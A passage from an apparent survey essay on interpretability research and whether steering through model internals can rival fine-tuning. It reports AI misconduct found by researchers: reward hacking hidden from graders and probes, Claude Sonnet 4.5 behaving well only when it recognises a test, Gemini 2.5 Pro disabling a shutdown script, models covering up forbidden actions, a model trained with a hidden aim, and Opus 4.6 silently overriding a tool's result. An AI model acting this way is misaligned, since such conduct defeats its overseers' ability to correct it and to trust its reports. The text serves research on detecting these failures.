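These agents are another reason to doubt that interpretation will always depend on human insight. But they can also help write better training data, so they don't necessarily give control through internals an advantage.

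Two replies raise questions about how far Goodfire's results extend. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to stay within the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A developer who wants to trace one decision through a large model therefore has more neurons to examine, even if each one is easy to interpret. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts the results came from and wants to see tests on jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that a model has to learn from its prompt. A developer would most want a reliable description on unusual inputs like these.

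Researchers outside Goodfire have also begun to defend using neurons to interpret models. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with SAE features. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, work from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (November 2026) tested three objections to using neurons. They looked at what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the residual stream, and checked their conclusions by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

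The first objection is that one neuron fires on several unrelated inputs. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. The inputs are unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

The second objection is that representations change from layer to layer, so the meaning of a neuron's output would depend on the layer. Shone and Dunlap found that the output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. If this holds widely, it could make steering easier, because a vector found in one layer would have a good chance of working in another. The third objection is that facts are spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap agree, but they found that these neurons generally represent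 concepts related to the fact, so a researcher can still see how the model recalls it.

They read what a neuron adds using the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a 2026 tool that translates a vector inside a model into the words that the vector makes the model more likely to produce. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, notes that the J-lens works mainly on single tokens and is most informative in the middle layers. So it probably works better for "John" than for a disposition such as honesty, which no single word expresses.

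### From readable to controllable

A developer can read a component correctly and still fail to control the model with it. For example, Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons. Suppose ten neurons each add 1 to the score of the right answer, which leads the next best answer by 6. A developer could read all ten correctly, but switching off any one of them wouldn't change the model's answer, because that takes switching off seven.

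A description can also fit several components when only one of them matters. In May 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team reported in its Transformer Circuits Thread that it had collected ten groups of three to five features with similar descriptions. In each group, only one feature changed the model's response to a given prompt when the team multiplied its activation by a negative number. For the question "What is the color of a sapphire?", three features all seemed to be about blue. They differed on closer inspection, since the examples that activated one of them most strongly were not specifically about blue. The groups show that a short label isn't enough to choose an intervention, but not how common the problem is, because the team selected for such cases.

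The best evidence in the other direction is Shone and Dunlap's second article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They chose neurons by their descriptions, by the texts that activated them most and by what they add to the output. Each neuron adds a fixed vector multiplied by its activation, so that vector can be used directly for steering. These vectors steered open models about as well as trained methods did, with no additional training or labelled examples. The trained methods appear to be other interpretability tools, such as steering vectors made from examples, so this isn't yet parity with fine-tuning. As detectors of harmful text, the neurons usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Readable parts of a model may therefore be more useful for changing behaviour than Google DeepMind's disappointing results with SAE classifiers suggest.

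### Steering along curves

A developer who picks the right concept can still get poor control by moving the activations in the wrong way. In 2023, Turner wondered why adding large vectors didn't take the network away from "the manifold of usual activations", the curved region where its activations normally lie. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, from Goodfire and academia, offered a partial answer in May 2026. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, they argue that ordinary steering often does leave this region, and that following the curve gives more natural results.

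They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the activations at layer 28 for each correct answer. The seven averages form a loop in the order of the week. The researchers reduced the activations to 64 dimensions and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. If h₀ and h₁ are the averages for the starting and final day, linear steering replaces the activation with

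(1 − t)h₀ + t h₁,

where t runs from 0 to 1. Manifold steering applies the same formula to positions along the curve, u₀ and u₁, and converts the result back into an activation.

Suppose a model represents the months of the year on a circle of radius 1, with January at (1, 0), April at (0, 1) and July at (−1, 0). Halfway from January to July, steering along the circle reaches April, while linear steering reaches (0, 0), which is equally far from every month and unlike any activation the model normally produces.

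In the experiments, linear steering made probability jump between days that were not neighbours. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* points out that near the middle of the path, linear steering sometimes favoured words that weren't days of the week. Manifold steering moved the probability smoothly from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Wurgaft and colleagues also fitted a curve to the model's normal output probabilities. The table shows how well two measures of distance between activations correlate with distance along that curve.

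| Task | Distance along the activation curve | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The relationship also held in reverse. When the researchers searched for interventions that would produce natural outputs, without using the activation curve in the search, the best path followed much the same curve. This makes it less likely that the curve was just a convenient fit to the data.

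The work explains one source of side effects and how to avoid it, but it is still some way from a tool that would replace fine-tuning. Linear steering and steering along the curve reach the same point at t = 1, so in this set-up the curve helps only someone who wants a point in between. That could be valuable for setting a trait to a moderate level, if the trait lies on a curve and the developer can find it. The curve was easy to fit for days and months because they come in a known order, but the equivalent for tact or honesty isn't obvious. The comparison was also with linear steering, so it doesn't show how close the method comes to matching training.

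Curvature may not be the main obstacle either. *How to track your tangent space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) splits activations into linear and multidimensional components and finds that the linear ones account for most of what is interpretable. If most behaviours are roughly linear, manifold steering will improve control of only a minority of concepts, and developers will need other explanations for the remaining side effects.

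### What graders do not see

The case for catching up also rests on a limit of reinforcement learning, which changes a model according to rewards that can depend only on what the grader observes. For example, a model might produce four answers to a programming task. One solves it, one fails, and two take a shortcut that passes the tests without doing the work. The written reasoning mentions one of the shortcuts but not the other. A grader that penalises mentioned shortcuts might give the genuine solution and the unmentioned shortcut 1 each, and the other two answers 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so GRPO gives the genuine solution and the unmentioned shortcut the same advantage, +1, and training makes both more likely.

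Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a similar case, a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the 26 per cent increase reflects the number of shortcuts, unmentioned ones became about four times as common. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline in mentions.

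The simplest remedy is a change to training. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the case to illustrate why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Although the training signal comes only from what graders observe, it can also change behaviour they haven't seen, for better or worse. Anthropic found, for example, that training on examples of ethical advice reduced blackmail in quite different tests.

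Training still can't separate two ways of thinking that always earn the same reward. Access to the internals could, if silent shortcuts leave a readable trace and developers can act on it without damaging the model. Google's case doesn't show that either condition holds. Mackey and colleagues also show that what the J-lens reads depends partly on how the network responds to activations outside its normal range. Under mild technical conditions, someone could change the reading arbitrarily, which could keep a misaligned model from being detected. Internal methods may therefore miss some problems too. For most everyday changes, such as tone or format, graders can see what they need to, so this argument gives developers little reason to switch from training.

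### Potts's reply, and what remains unproven

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, written for a meeting organised by Goodfire and Anthropic in August 2025, Christopher Potts defends the field more broadly. He responds to the objection that large networks are too complex to understand. He argues that they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to study than living things, which biologists have not given up trying to understand.

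Potts also answers an argument based on Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", which says that simple methods that scale up always beat systems built around human knowledge. Potts denies that interpretability has to produce such systems. He cites researchers who studied how transformers represent the position of each word, found the limits of the original scheme, and devised better ones that scaled well and helped models handle very long texts. His other examples include better language model designs that came from the discovery of induction heads, components that continue repeated patterns.

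These are good reasons to study models' internals, but most are weaker evidence for controlling models through them. One of Potts's examples is an improvement to steering. In the others, people learned something from the internals and used it to design a better network, which developers then trained in the usual way. Potts also reminds sceptics that neural networks and reinforcement learning were once out of fashion. That's a fair warning against dismissing a field, but it leaves out the neglected ideas that didn't later succeed.

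Potts admits that interpretability lacks a success in safety. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, traced the causes through informal analysis, and fixed it with better post-training and a new system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody identified particular weights or activations as responsible. If his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, Potts would rely on adversarial testing in the near term and treat interpretability as a long-term investment.

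The evidence since then has made legibility more plausible, especially for individual neurons on ordinary text. It hasn't shown that developers can use an accurate description to predict what an intervention will do on unfamiliar inputs, or that interventions can change values as thoroughly as they change topics and moods. It is also unproven that control through internals is improving faster than training, which it must do to catch up. The neuron and manifold studies compare methods at one point in time and don't track the gap.

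## The view that internals will guide training, not replace it

Some of the researchers closest to this question doubt that competition between internal control and training is the right thing to forecast. They expect developers to keep changing models through training, with interpretability helping at an earlier stage. It would help developers find what is wrong with a model and what caused it, and design the examples, losses and rewards for the next training run. A steering vector that works less well than fine-tuning could still be useful if it helps a developer find out what to fine-tune. Two of the best-known interpretability teams have moved towards this position, a year apart.

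### Google DeepMind's change of direction

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that their team had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks. Nanda is one of the founding figures of interpretability, and according to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, he thinks the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

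One of the team's reasons was that most existing techniques struggle with large models that reason at length and use tools. Another was that SAEs reconstruct activations with an error that shows no sign of going away. Also, when researchers switch off one component of a model, others compensate, so the experiment doesn't show clearly what the component did. The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, at first trying to reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer active features. It learned little from that early work about what SAEs were good for.

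The team now starts with a proxy task. This is a problem on a current model that gives measurable feedback and stands in for something that will matter in more capable models. The team tries the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the model's written reasoning.

Its main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to zero, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic took the difference in activations between a prompt about being tested and a prompt about talking to a real user, and subtracted it from the model's activations while it ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. SAEs did no better than this vector, which came from a single pair of prompts.

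Better data could not easily have replaced steering here, because it is very hard to write tests realistic enough to fool a capable model. But Anthropic used steering to measure the model. Improving the model's behavior would still require training or some other method.

The 8 per cent figure is also uncertain. Nanda and colleagues say that a core difficulty is checking that a change in behaviour comes from the model no longer recognising the test and isn't a side effect of the steering. Several vectors stopped Sonnet 4.5 from mentioning tests without making it blackmail anyone, so the measured rate depends on which vector the researchers choose. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the post, finds the result believable but objects that the post never explains how researchers would notice that a proxy task had stopped tracking the goal it stands for.

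In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that SAEs work well for generating hypotheses when researchers don't know what is happening in a model. He said steering vectors and linear probes work better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or manipulate. That comparison leaves out training, but the written post adds that fine-tuning or better data is often enough.

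Sometimes even that is unnecessary. The team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down while it was solving a series of math problems. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether to prioritize finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown. When the researchers stated in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

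One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued, much as Richard Ngo had against Segerie, that nobody can foresee the uses of the most important breakthroughs. The DeepMind team doesn't want the ambitious programme to stop, but thinks an additional researcher will usually achieve more on practical problems.

### Anthropic's change of direction

Anthropic's interpretability team later made a similar move. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the team used to focus on a long-term attempt to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and working out how these interact. The team now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It monitors models for misalignment that they don't put into words, traces unwanted behaviour to its causes, and still does some basic science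 on how models think and generalise.

DeepMind's explanation was largely disappointment with the old programme, while Lindsey puts more emphasis on urgency. Developers have relied on reading what models write, including their reasoning, and this is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Claude and other models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why.

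Lindsey also writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", because attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. One purpose of the team's work is to predict how a given kind of training will shape a model. On this view, poor generalization is a reason to guide training better, whereas believers in control through internals would see it as a reason to look for a substitute.

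Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but Lindsey's team has made progress in translating activations into text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production, though the team says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

These decisions are only weak evidence about whether steering will ever match training. A team that wants results within 18 months would drop a slower programme even if it expected that programme to succeed eventually. The decisions are better evidence about the near term, because both teams know the unpublished results and neither is pursuing a replacement for training.

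### Translating activations into text

The tool that best illustrates the diagnostic use is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced in May 2026. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives one activation h and writes a short explanation z. The reconstructor receives only the explanation and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises the average of

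‖h − R(z)‖²,

where R(z) is the reconstructor's guess. An explanation counts as good if someone who had only the explanation could rebuild the activation from it.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbaliser by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller reconstruction error. The researchers report the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for a reconstructor that always guesses the average activation and 1 for a perfect one. If guessing the average gives a squared error of 10 and the NLA gives 3, the fraction is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. Their NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

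This objective doesn't require the explanation to be true, or even readable. The researchers therefore first fine-tuned both copies on summaries of text that another Claude model had written, then penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from its starting point.

Anthropic used NLAs in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one transcript, the NLA explanations mentioned Russian well before the prompt mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". It seemed that the model kept treating the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers therefore suspected that some fine-tuning examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language. They searched for such examples and found them.

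The case fits the third view well, since the hypothesis came from the NLA and the fault was in the training data. It also shows that the value of a diagnosis is hard to measure. A short program that compared the languages of each prompt and its answer could have found the same examples, but only if somebody had thought to write it.

In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that the model had already worked out the answer and used that instead of the tool's. They mentioned deception only at the point where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive. A separate method, which traces the features that affect an output, supported the finding that the model had used its own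 answer. The distinction matters for training because a model that relies on its own arithmetic needs different examples from one that intends to mislead.

NLAs also picked up signs that the model recognised tests without saying so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plainer account of the work, reports such signs in 16 per cent of transcripts from a test of destructive actions during coding, where the model never voiced suspicion, and on 26 per cent of problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The rate was below 1 per cent in ordinary conversations with users.

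Nobody can check these rates against what the model represents, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the rates moved in the expected direction. The rates fell when the researchers steered the model against recognizing tests, and tended to fall when they rewrote prompts to look more realistic. The absolute figures mean less, since on the blackmail test the NLA detected fewer signs of recognition than the model's written reasoning contained, apparently because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response.

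The most controlled comparison is an auditing game. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in the reward models used for training, and to hide that it was doing so. This hidden aim produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An AI auditor had to find the aim. Without access to the training data, it succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with an NLA, and in less than 3 per cent with other tools, including SAEs.

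When the auditor could search the pretraining data, which contained invented documents about the flaws, searching alone worked well and the NLA added nothing. When the auditor had the data from all stages of training, it tended to search only the later stages, so the NLA did help. Ordinary data inspection can therefore match an NLA if the investigator knows where to look. Reading the internals helps most when the relevant data are missing, rare or hard to find among other data.

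NLAs also make false claims about the text in front of the model, at a substantial rate that did not fall during training. Their claims are more reliable when they concern general themes rather than specific details, or when they recur across several tokens. Readers can't check claims about the model's reasoning the way they can check claims about the text. A central complaint in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, by the blogger Yogesh, is that the verbaliser may hallucinate the very thoughts a developer is trying to monitor. The auditors confirmed each finding by another method, which works for a single investigation but would be hard to apply to millions of conversations. An NLA also writes hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads, which Anthropic considered impractical for large-scale monitoring during training.

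The same tool can also steer the model. When Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", the researchers edited the explanation to mention a mouse, reconstructed activations from the original and edited explanations, and added the difference to the model's activation. This changed the rhyme only about half the time, and some of the results were odd. The researchers were testing whether the explanations were causally connected to the output, and did not try to beat existing steering methods. Still, the result shows that an explanation can be good enough to guide an investigation but not to control the model.

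Researchers can also diagnose a model without NLAs. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, and used the differences to help an auditor find behaviour that the fine-tuning had hidden.

### Changing what fine-tuning teaches

After a diagnosis, developers often just fix the training data. Guided training goes further by using the model's internals during training, which could help when the data have a fault that can't be removed.

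Preventative steering uses persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training methods, explains how to make one. The developer describes a trait, such as sycophancy, in plain language, and an automated procedure generates contrasting texts for computing a mean-difference vector. The developer then chooses the layer where the vector steers the model most strongly.

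A developer can subtract the vector from a model that has picked up the unwanted trait. Preventative steering instead adds the vector during fine-tuning. The vector already shifts the activations in the direction that training on the data would, so the weights change less to produce that shift. The developer removes the vector after training.

Suppose the training data can be fitted only if the activations move 3 units along the persona vector. Let b be the shift that the weights learn and α the shift that the developer adds. If the loss is

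½(b + α − 3)²,

training ends at b = 3 − α. With no steering the finished model keeps the whole shift of 3. With α = 3 it keeps none, and with α = 5 it ends up 2 units on the other side, with less of the trait than it had at the start.

This sum shows why preventative steering can work and how it could go wrong. If 1 of the 3 units came from warmth that the developer wanted, and that warmth shares a direction with flattery, the method removes the warmth too. The developer must also know which trait to guard against.

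The obvious alternative to the vector is to delete or rewrite the examples that teach the trait. A developer who can identify those examples has little reason to prefer the vector. The vector is more useful when the trait is spread thinly over useful examples, as it might be in thousands of good medical answers that are all slightly sycophantic. Chen, Vyas and colleagues had uneven results with a related method, so any gains may not hold widely.

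Concept ablation fine-tuning, or CAFT, deals with cues that a model shouldn't rely on. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang developed it in a project that members of the DeepMind team supervised. As Nanda and colleagues tell it, the pair set themselves a deliberately hard task. Every training example contained a misleading cue, and they had to stop the model from learning it without changing any of the data. They first tried removing unwanted concept directions from the gradients, which failed. The method that worked removes the concept from the activations while the model trains. If the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the unwanted concept, the later layers receive

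h′ = h − UUᵀh.

They cannot use information in those directions to reduce the loss, so training has to find another way to fit the examples.

A small model shows the effect. Let x₁ be the input the developer wants the model to use and x₂ the misleading cue. Each is either +1 or −1, and in the training data both always equal the right answer. The model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent changes them equally and ends with w₁ = w₂ = 0.5. The model then fits the training data perfectly, but when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1 it gives 0, which is neither answer. If the developer sets x₂ to zero during training, w₂ stays at 0 and w₁ rises to 1. When x₂ is restored, the model correctly gives 1 in the same case.

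One application aimed to prevent emergent misalignment while still letting the model learn from its training examples. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated situations.

The task ruled out changes to the data, so success at it can't show that CAFT works better than changing the data. Adding a few examples in which x₁ and x₂ disagree would also solve the problem in the small model. The researchers were interested in cases where such examples are not realistically available. They mention a highly capable model that detects hints that it is in a training environment, since a developer can't easily produce training examples without such hints. If models keep getting better at detecting them, developers will have more use for CAFT and similar methods.

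### Probes as rewards and alarms

Developers can also use a model's internals in reinforcement learning, especially where rewards take a lot of compute to produce. For example, checking whether a long factual answer is true takes a strong model with web search. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) tested whether probes could do this with less compute. Its premise was that a model often represents whether a claim is doubtful, even when it states the claim confidently.

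Researchers at Goodfire used Gemma 3, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, and about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, picked out the factual claims in Gemma's answers and used web search to label each as supported or hallucinated. The researchers then trained two probes on Gemma's activations, one to find the claims and the other to estimate the probability that a claim is false.

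When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma gets a new prompt to keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes, which imitate Gemini's judgements, score the retractions and corrections. The reward is this score multiplied by ratings of the response's readability and relevance, so a zero on any of the three makes the reward zero.

The finished system was 58 per cent less likely to hallucinate than the original model and did about as well on standard benchmarks. To achieve this reduction, the system wrote 32 candidate responses to each alarm and used the probes to choose the best. The reduction has three parts.

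| Where the reduction came from | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model hallucinated less before any correction | 10 |
| Corrections inserted into an answer made the rest of it more accurate | 35 |
| Corrections resolved the claims they addressed | 13 |

Only the 10 points would remain if a user switched off the probes. The rest depends on a monitor running alongside the model. The most informative baseline is the original model with the same monitor and the same inserted corrections, but without the reinforcement learning. It achieved a reduction of roughly 31 per cent, so a little over half of the total reduction was available without training Gemma itself.

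The probes were a better source of reward than the original model's judgments of its own text. They were also about 90 times cheaper per rewarded response than Gemini with web search. This saving is the main argument for the probes, because they learn their standard from Gemini. A developer who could afford to use Gemini for every reward might do as well or better. But reinforcement learning uses many rewards, so the saving could decide whether a developer trains for factual accuracy at all.

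Developers can also use probes to detect problems in a training run without including the probes' output in the reward. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) found that three leading open models reward hacked, meaning they took a shortcut that earns the reward without doing the task, in 50 to 96 per cent of attempts on three benchmarks for AI agents. The researchers derived a direction from the difference in mean activations on simple, artificial code examples. The internet passages that most strongly activated this direction included one about computers built to do well on speed tests and another about a program that cheated by hiding information. Probes for the direction caught cases of reward hacking that a language model missed when it read the agents' written reasoning.

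Goodfire suggests pausing a run when the probes raise an alarm, then finding and repairing the tasks that reward cheating or can't be solved honestly. This would improve the training data without changing the training method. It is still an open question for the company whether this produces models that cheat less. A language model that reads every transcript could raise similar alarms, but it would be slower and cost much more, and it would miss some cases the probes catch.

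### When the signal becomes a target

The main objection to guided training is that a model trained against an internal signal may learn to hide what the signal measures. Developers could then no longer use the signal to check the model, just as they were coming to depend on that check.

Suppose a tendency to cheat depends on the sum of two activations, h₁ + h₂, and a probe reads only h₁. A model with activations (2, 0) cheats and sets off the probe. If training penalises the probe's reading, the model could move to (0, 0) and stop cheating, or to (0, 2) and cheat as much as before. Both moves lower the reading equally, so if cheating still earns a reward, training will favour the second. Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning had a similar result, reducing mentions of shortcuts and increasing the number of unmentioned shortcuts.

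Prasad and colleagues' design partly addresses this problem. Their reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes text written by the model being trained. Because the score depends only on that text, the model being trained can't raise it just by changing its own activations. It could still find wording that the probes overrate, which is a common problem with graders. Simple probes may make this less likely than a full language model acting as judge would, because they have fewer ways to fit the labels wrongly, but they don't rule it out.

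The frozen copy also suits some problems better than others. It can assess whether a sentence about chemistry is true, because that doesn't depend on who wrote the sentence. But a concealed reason for an action may exist only in the activations of the model that acted, so a frozen copy that reads the transcript might find no trace of it. To penalise that reason, a developer would then have to read the learner's activations directly, which brings the danger back.

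Preventative steering and CAFT avoid the problem in its simplest form, because neither rewards a low reading. But with CAFT, training can still use any trace of the concept that lies outside the removed directions. In the small model above, if a tenth of the misleading cue remains, the model relies on it very little and gives 0.98 instead of 1 when the cue and the right answer disagree. But if the model also represents what the developer wants at only a tenth of its former strength, it learns to rely on both equally and the answer falls back to 0. So removing a concept works best when the model has a clear alternative to use.

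Goodfire's proposal to pause runs and repair tasks puts less pressure on the signal, because no gradient pushes the reading down. But a laboratory that kept changing its training until the alarms stopped would still be selecting for models that don't set them off, though more slowly.

In their work on NLAs, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for a related danger, that the verbaliser and reconstructor might develop a private code in which ordinary-looking text carries hidden information. They paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the plain meaning. But in some early runs without the fine-tuning on summaries, the text degenerated into gibberish while the reconstructions kept improving. The researchers think that enough further training would probably produce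 a private code. The early runs show that a training score can rise while the readable signal is lost, although this happened in the tool that reads the model and did not involve a model evading the tool.

The 58 per cent reduction in hallucinations doesn't show whether the model's internal signals stayed readable after training with probe rewards. To test this directly, researchers could train one model with the probe reward and another with rewards from the expensive grader until both were equally accurate. They would then fit new probes to each model and check whether the remaining errors were harder to detect in the one trained with the probe reward.

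Until such tests are routine, a cautious developer can use one set of probes for rewards and keep other methods out of training for the final audit. NLAs suit the audit because they don't target one fixed property that a model could learn to avoid during training. Keeping the methods separate will be hard if few are available, or if whatever makes one fail tends to make the others fail too. It also forces a tradeoff, because the most accurate signal for an audit is often the one that would make the best reward.

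## Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

Steering vectors can guide training, but developers could also use them to change a model directly. Since January 2025, researchers have repeatedly compared this use with prompting and fine-tuning, usually by testing how well each method makes a model bring up a chosen concept. Learned interventions now do about as well as LoRA on this task, but prompting has been harder to beat. Vectors read off the model at first did much worse than both LoRA and prompting, and have closed only part of the gap.

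### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test that most later work has reused. It uses sets of 500 concepts, such as terms related to apple trees, drawn from published lists of SAE features for the two- and nine-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. Each method had to make the model work a concept into its answers to ordinary instructions, such as a request for a poem, without spoiling the answers. Methods that learn from examples received 72 answers that contained the concept and 72 that did not.

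Another language model then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for containing the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The answer's score is the harmonic mean of the three grades,

3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency),

or 0 if any grade is 0. An answer with grades of 2, 1 and 2 scores 3/(0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. An answer that just repeats "apple tree" might get 2 for the concept, but it gets 0 for the instruction and so 0 overall. This stops a method from winning by turning up its strength until the text falls apart. The researchers chose each method's strength on half of the test instructions and measured its score on the other half.

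| Method | How it works | Average score (maximum 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Another model writes an instruction to include the concept | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Learned intervention on a few directions, applied to the prompt's tokens | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model only) | Training of all weights | 0.676 |
| LoRA | Training of a small correction to the weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Learned intervention along one direction | 0.543 |
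| Difference of means | Vector read off the model | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | Vector read off the model | 0.165 |

SAEs scored about 0.165, which is what a method would score if one answer in twelve were perfect and the rest failed. This result was particularly bad because the concepts came from descriptions of the SAEs' own features.

Fine-tuning did not outperform prompting either. LoReFT beat LoRA, and on the smaller model LoReFT and prompting both scored 0.71, while full fine-tuning, tested only on that model, scored 0.68. On the larger model, prompting scored 1.07 and LoReFT 0.77. The comparison between models is rough because their lists of concepts differed, but it makes sense that prompting would gain more from a better model, since developers train models to follow prompts but not to respond well to a steering vector.

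### Gemini gets better at reading prompts

In 2023, Alex Turner conjectured that simple arithmetic on activations could deeply change a model. He later worked with Mark Kurzeja and others at Google DeepMind on steering Gemini 1.5, a production model, and they reported the results in 2025. Simple averaged vectors had worked on Gemini 1.0 but did not seem to work on 1.5, so the team trained its vectors by gradient descent. Their method, BiDPO, trains a vector so that adding it makes the right answer more likely than the wrong one, and subtracting it makes the right answer less likely.

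The team trained on 256 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. On the first version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, the steering vector raised the score by 16 percentage points and LoRA raised it by 17.8. Putting the same 256 questions and answers into the prompt raised it by only 4. A team at Google that tried the vectors in its own work strongly preferred them to system prompts.

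After Google upgraded Gemini 1.5, the vector still raised the score from 75 to 92.6 per cent, but the 256 examples in the prompt now gave 95 per cent and LoRA at least as much. LoRA also gained 13 points from just 16 examples, which weakened the argument that vectors need less data. The other team at Google changed its mind and strongly preferred the system prompt. An apparent benefit on a separate hallucination test came from reversed labels in the data.

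Turner and Kurzeja called the result "largely negative" and ended the project. They had also come to doubt the quality of TruthfulQA, so the experiment is weak evidence on whether a vector can make a model more truthful, but it is more useful for comparing steering with prompting. The vector's gain hardly changed between model versions, and it lost its lead because examples in the prompt helped the new model much more. A lead over prompting on one model may therefore not hold on another.

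### Training better vectors

The training method may have caused some of the trouble. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (May 2025), by some of the researchers behind AxBench, tried the same algorithm on Gemma 2. Steering with it scored 0.217 at one layer of the nine-billion-parameter model, while prompting scored 1.075. The researchers suspect that the algorithm keeps the steered model too close to the original. A model answering a programming question will almost never mention the Golden Gate Bridge unprompted, so a vector that makes it do so has to change the model's behavior a lot.

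Their replacement, reference-free preference steering (RePS), removes that restraint. For each instruction it uses a steered answer s, which contains the concept, and an ordinary answer o, which doesn't. With the vector added, it computes

Δ = (β/|s|) log p(s) − (1/|o|) log p(o),

where p is the probability that the model gives to an answer and |s| and |o| are the answers' lengths in tokens. The weight β is at least 1, and it grows if the unmodified model finds the steered answer unlikely. The loss is −log σ(Δ), where σ is the function 1/(1 + e^−Δ).

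Suppose β = 1, and the average log-probability per token is −1.5 for the steered answer and −0.5 for the ordinary one. Then Δ = −1 and the loss is 1.31. If training reverses the two figures, Δ = 1 and the loss falls to 0.31. A second term removes the vector's direction from the activations wherever it is present, and rewards the model for preferring the ordinary answer. Together, the two terms train one vector both to introduce a concept and to suppress it. The researchers also varied the vector's strength at random, which made training more stable.

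| Model and layer | Vector, ordinary loss | Vector, RePS | LoRA, RePS | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
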